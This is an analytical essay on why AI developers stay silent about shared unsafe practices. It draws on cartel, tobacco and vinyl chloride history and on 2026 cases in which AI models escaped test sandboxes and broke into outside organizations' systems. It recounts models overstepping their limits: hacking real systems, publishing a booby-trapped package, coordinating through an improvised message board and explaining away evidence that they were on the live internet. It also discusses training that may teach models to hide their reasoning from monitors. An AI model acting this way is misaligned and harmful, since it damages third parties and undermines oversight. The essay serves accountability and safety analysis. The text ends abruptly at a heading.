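# Breaking mutual silence among AI developers about shared unsafe practices

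## What mutual silence is and who could break it

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, commonly test their models before release by asking them to break into computers. Suppose three of these companies run this test in environments that aren't fully isolated from the internet. Each has seen its own models get out and enter strangers' systems, and none has told anyone. Customers and regulators learn nothing, and no company has an obvious reason to speak first, even if it suspects the other two have the same problem.

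Mutual silence occurs when each firm could reveal a shared unsafe practice and none does, whether or not they have agreed to stay silent. A shared unsafe practice is a way of working that raises risk and that several developers follow, even if no law forbids it. The definition includes lawful practices because the law may not clearly require ordinary precautions. Sealing off a test environment and monitoring it continuously are ordinary good practice in computer security, but ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a trade-press review of cases from 2026, found no settled legal standard of care for AI tests.

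Outsiders have little information about what AI developers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, described "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information.

A case similar to the imagined one became public in the summer of 2026. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached the internet during tests with one contractor, the security-testing company Irregular, and had compromised outside organizations (Semafor, *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). The tests took place in sandboxes, closed computer environments meant to keep a model away from outside systems. The models ran without their usual safeguards so that their raw ability could be measured, and Irregular had mistakenly left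 the internet connection open. Anthropic conceded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The security specialist Katie Moussouris told Osmonbekov, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026), that she was surprised none of the three companies had been watching more closely. The companies' shared practice, then, was to trust that someone had configured the sandbox correctly.

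Which developers share the practice depends on how broadly it is defined. OpenAI had a separate and more serious failure in its own test environment, where models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Irregular was not involved. If the practice is "running dangerous tests without enough containment", it covers both failures. But their mechanisms have little in common, which is why ComplexDiscovery warned against treating them as the same failure repeated. A developer that admits to an open connection has disclosed nothing about anyone's unknown software flaws.

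### Three kinds of silence

From outside, silence looks much the same whatever its cause, and three causes are easy to confuse.

The firms may have agreed to keep quiet, as carmakers did. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Car industry settles competition law case*, manufacturers agreed not to advertise when their vehicles beat the required minimum of 85% recyclability. Most of them kept this up from May 2002 to September 2017. They set out the arrangement in a document, the "ELV Charta", which was meant to "avoid a competitive race". Emails and meeting minutes referred to it, some manufacturers challenged others who broke it, and a European trade association chaired meetings and intervened when members broke the agreement. Ten manufacturers and two trade bodies agreed to pay about £77.7 million for this and for a related agreement on recycling scrap cars. The European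 Commission imposed fines of around €458 million in its own case, and EUbusiness reported that the conduct included "agreeing to remain silent" about recycled materials in new cars. Some of what the carmakers hid would have reflected well on them, but hiding it spared them from competing on recyclability.

Firms can also stay silent without discussing it, because each expects the others to stay silent and does better as long as they do. The equivalent in pricing is tacit collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes it as informal cooperation in which firms observe and match each other's moves without direct communication. (The paper is mainly about AI agents that collude, but it begins with human markets.) In a 1993 decision that the law firm Winston & Strawn quotes, the US Supreme Court called tacit collusion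 a process "not in itself unlawful".

Several of the conditions that Idowu and colleagues list as favorable to collusion describe frontier AI fairly well: a few firms that interact repeatedly, high barriers to entry, and weak outside monitoring. Mutual silence may even be easier to sustain than price collusion, because a firm can secretly undercut a price for a while, but rivals can immediately see who made a public disclosure.

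Developers may also be silent because nobody has looked for the problem. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open connection until Anthropic searched its own records, which it did because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The search covered 141,006 test runs. It began on July 23 and by the next day had found three intrusions, the earliest from April.

This is parallel ignorance, and it was easy to remedy. The evidence had been in the company's files for up to three months, and finding it took about a day. A firm that gains nothing from disclosure also gains little from looking, and it may prefer to be able to say truthfully that it did not know about a failure. Ignorance can therefore be partly chosen, and an outsider will have trouble telling it from restraint. Still, the developers' accounts of the Irregular incidents give no sign of an agreement to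 hide them, and on the available evidence ignorance is the better explanation for why Anthropic stayed silent from April to July.

What a firm can reveal by confessing depends on why the firms were silent. A cartel member holds evidence against its partners, because any good evidence of an agreement, such as a shared document or the minutes of a meeting, implicates the others who took part. Mercedes-Benz, for example, took part in the carmakers' agreements and then reported them to the CMA. A developer that confesses to a leaky sandbox may hold evidence only about itself. OpenAI's announcement in July gave Anthropic a reason to check its own tests but did not reveal the faults in them.

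Tacit restraint falls somewhere in between. A confessing firm might have an internal memo arguing that it should say nothing because its competitors follow the same unsafe practice. Such a memo would prove what its author believed about the competitors but little about what they did.

### Who could speak, and what they know

The developer has the fullest record. It can hold the transcript of every test run, including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, which people can read to look for misbehavior. Anthropic could therefore report more than that one of its models had published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. In its reasoning, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and had then wrongly concluded that the environment was a simulation. No outsider who found the package could have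 reconstructed that reasoning. Developers have a large amount of such material. In *AI*, a newsletter post drawing on Axios reporting, Parekh (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved unexpectedly.

A rival can usually only infer that another lab shares an unsafe practice. Engineers who discover that their contractor left a connection open can guess that the contractor's other clients have the same problem, but a guess is a poor basis for a public accusation. Occasionally a rival has firmer evidence. In an August 4 notice about outside tests of its models, OpenAI (2026) described a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, in which an OpenAI model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. OpenAI also said that Irregular had told it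 of related incidents at other labs. OpenAI did not name the labs in either case.

Employees know one part of the company in detail but may know nothing about the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and saw instances of internet access that the test's rules did not allow. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Some people at the firm therefore knew, but not the ones deciding whether it was safe to resume testing.

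Insiders can also know more than their company will confirm. Mann's article *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* broke the news of Meta's case, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, who may or may not have been employees. They identified the model and the contractor, and one said the model had made changes inside the victim's systems. Meta confirmed the breach and, as CTV News reported, attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta did not confirm the changes.

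Only outside evaluators and contractors routinely see several developers' work at once. Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's own models. No developer could have made that connection alone. But the developers are Irregular's clients, and an evaluator that exposes its clients may lose them. ComplexDiscovery points out that the contracts are not public, so it is hard to know what Irregular was free to say, or to whom. An evaluator that works with several developers can also miss problems, as Irregular missed the fault in its own environment. A government evaluator has different constraints. The UK institute noticed through its own monitoring that models had gone beyond the limits of its test, informed OpenAI within a week, and published its own account.

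A victim may notice a break-in but often doesn't know who was responsible. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems without help and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). By contrast, the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that a model had been inside their systems.

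Some unsafe practices have no outside victim and involve no contractor. For example, Anthropic tries not to train its models on their chain of thought, because this might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning from people checking it for signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a fraction of training runs had accidentally done so because of several misconfigurations. If a second developer had the same fault, it would leave no trace on anyone else's servers. The developer's own staff would have to find it, and only the company or insiders who had seen the evidence could report it.

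### Leniency, amnesty and rewards

Authorities in other fields have long dealt with firms and people who know of violations and keep quiet. Three of the methods they use could be tried with AI developers.

Leniency is full or partial relief from penalties for a cartel member that confesses and cooperates. It usually comes with a first-in rule, under which only the first firm to confess gets full relief, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. In the carmakers' case, Mercedes-Benz paid no fine to the CMA. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot Citroën and Vauxhall, asked for leniency after the investigation had started and received a 45% leniency reduction, while Mitsubishi received 25%. BMW and Volkswagen got no leniency reduction, only the 20% discount given to every party that settled.

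An amnesty window is a limited period in which any violator can self-report, or disclose its own violation to the authority, on reduced terms known in advance. A violator doesn't have to be the first to report or to have conspired with anyone, so the window is a closer match for violations that many firms have committed separately.

A whistleblower reward is a payment to an individual whose information leads to a penalty. It is usually a share of that penalty, but schemes vary. The CMA, for example, offers up to £250,000 for information that leads to a cartel investigation. Whistleblower protections, by contrast, shield the person from retaliation but pay nothing. Bommasani and colleagues counted protections among the key instruments for making AI developers more transparent.

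Leniency, amnesty and rewards do not directly address parallel ignorance. A company cannot confess to what is in logs it has not read, and its employees cannot report it, so these measures help in that case only if they give someone a reason to read the logs. All three also depend on penalties, because leniency and amnesty remove part of a penalty and a reward is normally paid out of one. If a developer's sandbox leaked and no law required it to hold, the developer has no penalty to reduce, and an employee who knows about the leak has no fine to share in.

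## Why exposing a rival does not pay

A developer with a leaky sandbox could lose customers if a competitor told them about the leak, even if the developer faced no fine. A simple calculation shows when the competitor would want to disclose it.

Exposing a rival brings a firm some gain, g, in customers or standing. It also creates a probability, s, that somebody exposes the firm in return, at a cost of L. And the firm has to bear R, its own share of any reaction against the whole industry, such as new rules or lost trust. If it cares only about these amounts, it speaks only if

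g > sL + R

The formula compares speaking with a silence that costs nothing, so it assumes that the secret will otherwise keep. (The first-in rule in cartel leniency attacks this assumption.)

This example uses two developers, A and B, and invented amounts in millions of dollars. In the first case, only B has a leaky sandbox, and A expects to win business worth 100 by exposing it. A has embarrassments of its own, but there is only a 5% chance that one comes out in return and costs it 300, for an expected loss of 15. A's share of the cost of new testing rules is 40. Subtracting both from the 100 leaves A with an expected gain of 45.

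Now suppose that A's sandbox leaks too. Customers who leave B over the leak have little reason to move to A once they suspect it of the same thing, so the gain falls to 30. The chance of a counter-exposure rises to 70%, for an expected loss of 210. A would be paying 250 to earn 30. Either change alone would be enough to keep it quiet:

| Case | g | s | L | R | Net result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
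| Only B offends | 100 | 5% | 300 | 40 | +45 |
| Both offend | 30 | 70% | 300 | 40 | −220 |
| Both offend, but customers still switch to A | 100 | 70% | 300 | 40 | −150 |
| Both offend, but A's secret is fairly safe | 30 | 5% | 300 | 40 | −25 |

The high chance of retaliation is plausible because B, once exposed, has already suffered the harm that kept it quiet. Showing that A does the same thing makes B look ordinary. Reporters and regulators will probably ask A the same questions anyway. A has reason to hold back even if it isn't sure of its own guilt, because with a gain of 100, a 20% chance of counter-exposure is enough to eliminate the expected profit. A third developer with a sound sandbox would make exposing B even less worthwhile, since the customers B loses may go there instead of to A.

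R is the hardest of these amounts to estimate, and for a clean firm it could be negative. If the new rules require what A already does, they cost A little and B a lot, and A might welcome them. So the account gives much stronger reason to expect silence from firms that share the practice than from one that doesn't.

### Why a clean firm might speak first

A developer with a good record can also prove that its own sandbox is sealed, without accusing anyone, and leave customers to wonder about everyone else's. In theory that could be enough to break the silence. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace the argument to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981): if sellers know their own quality and can prove it for free, rational customers will assume the worst about any seller that stays quiet, so sellers will disclose, a result economists call unravelling.

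Suppose customers know that four developers have safety records worth 100, 70, 40 and 10 to them, but not which developer has which. While all four are silent, customers value each at the average, 55. The best developer therefore gains by proving that its record is worth 100. The remaining three now average 40, so the developer worth 70 proves its record too. That lowers the average to 25, and the developer worth 40 does the same. Customers can then work out the worst developer's record from its silence.

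If this always happened, mutual silence would need no remedy. But Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the basic result, and several look doubtful for AI safety.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. A developer that wants to prove its tests are well contained must let someone examine its systems and records, which takes staff time and may reveal trade secrets. Suppose this costs 35 in the example above. The best firm still gains by disclosing, since it keeps 65 instead of 55. The second-best would keep only 35, against 40 if it stays silent, so disclosure stops after one firm. A firm that publishes a clean record this year may also have to explain itself if it publishes nothing next year. Dranove and Jin cite work by Grubb (2007) on sellers who hold back good results for this reason.

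The argument also holds only if outsiders know that a silent firm has something to disclose. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that bad sellers can hide among uninformed ones. In the example with four equally likely records, suppose each developer has only an even chance of having checked its own. Developers that find 100 or 70 disclose it. The silent group then contains those that found 40 or 10 and those that never looked, and its average value is 45. A developer with a record of 10 is therefore better off by 35 than it would be if everyone knew that it had checked. Because some firms leave their logs unread, as described earlier, firms that have read theirs can hide bad findings by staying silent.

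Forcing firms to disclose may not fix this. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and Shavell (1994), whose work Dranove and Jin summarize, showed that a firm that must publish whatever it finds may choose to investigate less. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects.

Unravelling starts with a firm that has good news to disclose, and there may be no such firm. If all four developers have records worth 10 or 20 and customers believe the average is 55, even the best of them loses by telling the truth, and its disclosure hurts the others too. Dranove and Jin use this mechanism, which they credit to Milgrom and Roberts (1986), to explain why every cigarette maker was reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. The maker of the least harmful cigarette would still have been telling customers that its own product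 was dangerous.

Customers may also fail to infer bad news from silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the players who withheld information predicted the receivers' reactions fairly accurately. Choosing an AI supplier is very different from playing a laboratory game, and a large corporate customer may be more suspicious than an experimental subject. But customers get very little feedback about hidden safety failures, and players in the experiment were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback.

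### A shared reputation

The term R depends on how far outsiders blame a whole industry for one firm's failure. When observers can't judge firms separately, one firm's conduct affects what they think of the rest. The term "reputation commons", from King, Lenox and Barnett (2002), describes this shared standing. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) treat such spillovers, good or bad, as externalities that arise from association.

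In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how accidents in the US chemical industry affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. They studied 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 and tracked prices for five days after each. Before the December 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, when a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people, an average accident cut the share prices of other firms in the same part of the industry by about 0.3%. In the years after Bhopal, it cut them by about 1.1%, or $1.1 billion for a company worth $100 billion. The firms that had the accidents lost a comparable amount, about 1.0% on average over the whole period.

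Bystanders can even suffer more than the company at fault. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. A General Motors executive who knew of a fault in a Ford would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a later paper on European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that it depends largely on the industry's worst member.

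These share-price studies measure reactions to accidents and recalls, and a rival's accusation might work differently, since the accuser at least looks vigilant. The spillover can also shrink. After the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation program that included a lot of public outreach, one firm's accident had a negligible effect on other firms' share prices. Barnett and King credit the program mainly with limiting the fallout from accidents at participating firms, perhaps because it gave neighbors and officials more information. They found no sign that it gave participants extra protection from accidents at other firms, and earlier research had found that participants didn't cut pollution faster than non-participants. An industry can apparently reduce the damage its members' failures do to one another without reducing the number of failures.

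For an AI developer, that might reduce R and make it easier to speak out. But firms can also use a trade body that coordinates communication to agree on what to leave out, as the chemical industry did a decade before Bhopal.

### Tobacco: an agreement not to find out

As part of their silence, the large US cigarette makers had a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep biological research on smoking and health, such as experiments that exposed animals to smoke, out of their own laboratories. Helmut Wakeham, who directed research at Philip Morris, referred to the agreement in a November 1968 memo arguing that the company needed such research because competitors were already doing it. The US Department of Justice later gave the memo its own section in a document for its case against the industry.

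Allenbach and Zeckhauser call the deliberate choice not to learn "strategic information asceticism", and the cigarette makers had a strong motive for it. When smokers' families sued, the companies argued that they knew of no link between smoking and disease and had no laboratory working on the question. If a plaintiff's lawyer had obtained a single in-house study from one company, it could have ruined that defense for all of them.

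The tobacco companies' ignorance was partly feigned. Federal judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they recognized the growing evidence of harm internally before 1964 while jointly denying it in public. An industry document from 1963 described nicotine as addictive, yet in 1994 the heads of the seven largest US tobacco companies each testified to Congress that it was not.

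Companies also broke the agreement. R.J. Reynolds ran an animal laboratory until 1970. That year Philip Morris found a research institute for sale in Cologne, Germany, and arranged to buy it through a Swiss subsidiary to hide its involvement. A Swedish professor acted as go-between, and a Philip Morris scientist wrote a note by hand listing which messages to destroy. In the 1980s the institute found that sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end of a cigarette, harmed rats more than the smoke that smokers inhale. It wrote more than 800 reports on sidestream smoke between 1981 and 1989, but appears to have published no paper on it before 1994.

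Philip Morris cheated on the agreement not to do research but still kept silent. The formula explains why. If Philip Morris had announced that Reynolds cigarettes cause cancer, it would have implied the same about its own brand, Marlboro. It would have gained almost nothing, and Reynolds would almost certainly have exposed it in return, so it had little reason to speak out even without an agreement.

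Liggett, the smallest of the big US cigarette makers with about 2% of the market, finally broke with the other companies. It settled with five states in March 1996 and with a larger group a year later, bringing the total to 22. In the second settlement, it acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes disease, and agreed to hand over internal documents, including records of meetings with the other companies' lawyers. Those companies went to court to stop the release.

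Liggett's position differed from its rivals'. The lawsuits could have bankrupted it even if it stayed silent, and settling capped what it would have to pay. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, was also trying to win control of the much larger RJR Nabisco when it made the first deal, and protection from lawsuits might have helped him. Most importantly, Liggett would have borne little of the cost of any industry-wide reaction. If that reaction had cost $10 billion, divided by market share, Liggett would have paid about $200 million and Philip Morris, with nearly half the market, almost $5 billion. This suggests that a small firm in serious trouble is the most likely to talk.

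Breaking ranks benefited Liggett again in 2006. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, Kessler exempted it from the remedies she imposed on seven other corporate defendants. These remedies included corrective television and newspaper advertising and a ban on terms such as "light" and "low tar".

Liggett was only partly responsible for ending the silence. Leaked documents from another company, Brown & Williamson, had been circulating since 1994, and the states were already suing before Liggett settled. The largest release came from a 1998 settlement with Minnesota, which required six companies to open millions of pages of internal records.

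It is hard to judge how much the gentlemen's agreement mattered. Most of what is known about it comes from later references in company papers, and at least two of the companies did the research anyway. Historians also disagree about how much the industry's silence hid. Those who testified for the companies argued that Americans had long known smoking was dangerous. Others, including Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor, who testified against the companies, have argued that the industry's campaign kept people in doubt long after the science was settled. If the first group is right, there was less to expose, which would be another reason nobody stood to gain much from exposing it.

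### Vinyl chloride: an agreement not to tell

In 1972, Dow and other US producers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, signed a secrecy agreement with European companies that were funding research on it. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, reports that the agreement covered the findings of Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna. He had found liver and kidney tumors in animals that breathed the gas at 250 parts per million, half the concentration then allowed in US workplaces. European and American companies discussed the results on November 14, 1972, at the Washington headquarters of the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the US trade body. Before describing the European work, a representative of the British company ICI insisted that everyone clear the tables of notepaper.

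By then the companies had been sharing bad news privately for more than a decade. In 1959 a Dow toxicologist told a colleague at the chemical company B.F. Goodrich that the 500 ppm limit would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. In 1964 a Goodrich doctor, John Creech, found workers with acroosteolysis, a rare and extremely painful disease in which bone breaks down. At a private meeting in 1966, company medical staff from both continents heard that the disease affected 1% of PVC plant workers and 6% of those who cleaned the vats. Goodrich asked the other firms to "use discretion", and none of them told workers, regulators or the public.

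Those exchanges made every firm vulnerable. Each had run its plants at gas levels that its own or a competitor's scientists thought unsafe, and each knew that the others knew. A record from 1967 also expressed the fear that people would conclude PVC food packaging was dangerous too, which would have been "very damaging for industry". In 1969, university researchers funded by the trade body reported that ventilation should keep the gas below 50 ppm. The trade body's health committee voted seven to three against accepting the report as written. All ten members, including the three who had been willing to accept the original, then voted for a version stating that the cause of the disease was unknown.

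The secrecy agreement soon conflicted with a legal duty. In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, made a mandatory request for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. Representatives of Dow, Union Carbide, Ethyl and the trade association met the agency that July. They mentioned an older Italian study that had found cancers in rats at 30,000 ppm, but left out Maltoni's results at 250 ppm.

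Creech, not a competitor, ended the silence, or at least made it very hard to maintain. He identified four Goodrich workers who had died between 1968 and 1973 of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that killed only about two dozen people a year in the whole country. Maltoni's animals had developed the same cancer. Goodrich told the government on January 22, 1974, and issued a press release the next day about three of the deaths, without accusing anyone. Soffritti and colleagues think Maltoni's data influenced the decision to disclose. Goodrich probably also saw that such an unusual cluster in one plant, already known to its own doctor, would not stay private for long.

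Regulators cut the limit to 50 ppm that April and to 1 ppm within months. The industry had forecast that the stricter standard could cost as much as $90 billion and two million jobs. A later analysis put the actual cost of compliance at $278 million, less than one three-hundredth of that. If the companies believed their forecast, they had stayed silent for years partly out of fear of a reaction that turned out to be affordable. But they may not have believed it, since they were using it to fight the rule.

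Most of this history comes from company files that lawyers obtained in lawsuits and that the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner used in their book *Deceit and Denial*. Soffritti and colleagues rely heavily on the book. Chemical companies facing a later suit hired another historian, Philip Scranton, who attacked its methods and ethics, and Markowitz and Rosner published a rebuttal. Part of the disagreement is about motive. Confidentiality for unpublished research is ordinary, and Maltoni himself presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, where regulators apparently took no notice. That makes the secrecy agreement look less secretive than some accounts suggest. It does not explain why, at the July meeting, the companies withheld the finding that mattered most for the legal limit from the responsible agency, which had asked for everything.

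## What AI developers disclosed in 2026 and what prompted them

In 2026, AI developers disclosed two kinds of shared failure within a few months, whereas the cigarette and vinyl chloride makers had stayed silent for years. At least two companies had accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to reward systems during training, which can teach models to hide it. At several companies, AI agents had reached outside systems during tests. Some companies found their own failures and reported them within days, while others disclosed theirs only after a victim, a reporter or an independent researcher had.

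### Graders that read the reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The grader is often another language model that reads a transcript of the attempt. If the transcript includes the chain of thought, a model that writes down its plan to fake a result can score worse than one that fakes the result without mentioning it. Training may then lead the model to stop writing down such plans but keep faking results.

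Anthropic reported this error before OpenAI did. In a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that a technical fault had exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward system, and that the same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety group Redwood Research criticized Anthropic in a post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought), which pointed to two earlier exposures. One came from a separate fault late in the training of Opus 4.6 and affected less than 0.01% of samples. The other involved Opus 4, when Anthropic seems to have had no clear position on whether to avoid such training.

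Redwood Research thought that noticing the fault that affected 8% of episodes should have taken a few person-hours, because anyone who read 100 random grader inputs and knew what to look for would probably have caught it. A random sample of 100 would miss a fault that common only about once in 4,000 tries, but it would have had at most a 1% chance of including the rarer fault.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from graders. In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had made the same kind of mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A new automated system had found the error in past training runs. Anthropic's report may have been one reason OpenAI looked, but the fact that OpenAI's disclosure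 came later is weak evidence for that. OpenAI also had its own reasons to look, since it already had a policy against grading reasoning and had recently introduced tests of how well people could monitor that reasoning.

OpenAI showed Redwood a draft in advance and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood mostly agreed that the error had probably done little damage. It estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the error would otherwise have caused. Some of the remaining worry concerned effects too rare to measure. For example, if one affected transcript in a thousand mentioned a wish for power and the grader marked down only those, average scores would hardly change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning it. Redwood tentatively estimated a 3% chance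 that the training had suppressed such statements.

A tighter estimate would require knowing how much RL OpenAI had done, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive and did not disclose. Redwood Research added that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting favorable evidence.

Anthropic disclosed first and drew some criticism. Redwood called its processes inadequate in a headline and held up OpenAI as the better example, although OpenAI's training had the same kind of fault. OpenAI got a gentler reception when it disclosed, but going second may not be the reason. Its error was smaller, since the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of transcripts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI had invited criticism before publishing. The criticism of Anthropic was also modest. Redwood thanked Anthropic for its openness, encouraged more of it, and said that these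 incidents weren't representative of how carefully Anthropic generally carried out its safety work.

The misplaced praise may matter more than the criticism. Unravelling works only if outsiders treat silence as bad news, yet Redwood's researchers, who know this subject as well as almost anyone, gave a silent company the benefit of the doubt. They had some positive evidence, including transcripts in which an older OpenAI model openly wrote about its intent to misbehave and reports that OpenAI staff were working hard on the problem, but all of it was compatible with the fault.

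The two disclosures leave open whether Google, Meta or xAI has made the same mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to notice the trouble that led to its July disclosure. The first came in late May, when a team saw the message board. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using an internal software repository as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The repository crashed on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

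OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public announcement on July 16. The next day, as a Hugging Face customer, it asked the company whether the breach had affected its data. A separate internal alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on July 21.

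OpenAI disclosed one day after it made the connection, 24 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after the sightings in May. The one-day figure is the fairest measure of its willingness to disclose. The longer delays mostly reflect its failure to recognize sooner that it had something to disclose, and OpenAI conceded in August that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

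Even the one-day figure does not show that OpenAI would have gone public on its own. By July 20 the victim had announced the breach, held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, and was comparing findings with OpenAI's staff, so OpenAI would have found it very hard to stay silent.

An outside review covers only part of this history. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had limited the review to the period from June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the reviewers read dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover the sightings in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's own account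 is therefore the fullest one of who at the company knew what before July.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the review. METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It said these considerations had affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its findings. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR have access entirely at OpenAI's discretion and want to stay on good terms with the company.

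### Anthropic's search and the shared contractor

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs, which it began doing two days later. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. It published its findings on July 30, six days after finding the three intrusions and at least three months after the earliest of them, and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. Irregular publicly thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency", according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

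OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review, but Anthropic discovered a gap in it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

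Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the intrusions. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. The later assessment found that the models had considerable evidence to the contrary and tended to explain it away. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote, and that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. A rule that rewards developers for disclosing fastest would presumably lead to more errors like this.

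Irregular had built all four tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This seems right about how the models got out, although Anthropic's assessment suggests the models' own behavior made the consequences worse.

A contractor with several large clients can repeat one mistake across an industry. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes its partners as the world's top frontier AI labs. Before July, at least two of them had the same fault without knowing it, so their silence didn't require any thought about rivals.

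Meta's case, also from a test with Irregular, became public through a news report, so it is unclear when Meta first knew and whether it would have disclosed anything without that report.

Google was among the last large developers to disclose a case, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The news came on September 19, about two months after OpenAI's statement and seven weeks after Anthropic urged others to check. A Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed this to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Kitson, 2026) quoted Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, who said the model had guessed credentials for websites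 "it thought were part of the test". Her explanation resembles the one Anthropic first gave and later revised.

A company probably finds it easier to disclose a failure when it can blame a contractor. If it says that its supplier left a connection open, and that its rivals had the same trouble, it admits less than a company whose own staff built the faulty system. The disclosures that followed Anthropic's were therefore probably easier to make than disclosures of most other safety failures would be.

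The UK AI Security Institute had fewer reasons to keep quiet. On August 4 it published its own account of one of its tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic noted that, unlike in the Irregular cases, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. It planned to study the incident after the institute's report.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

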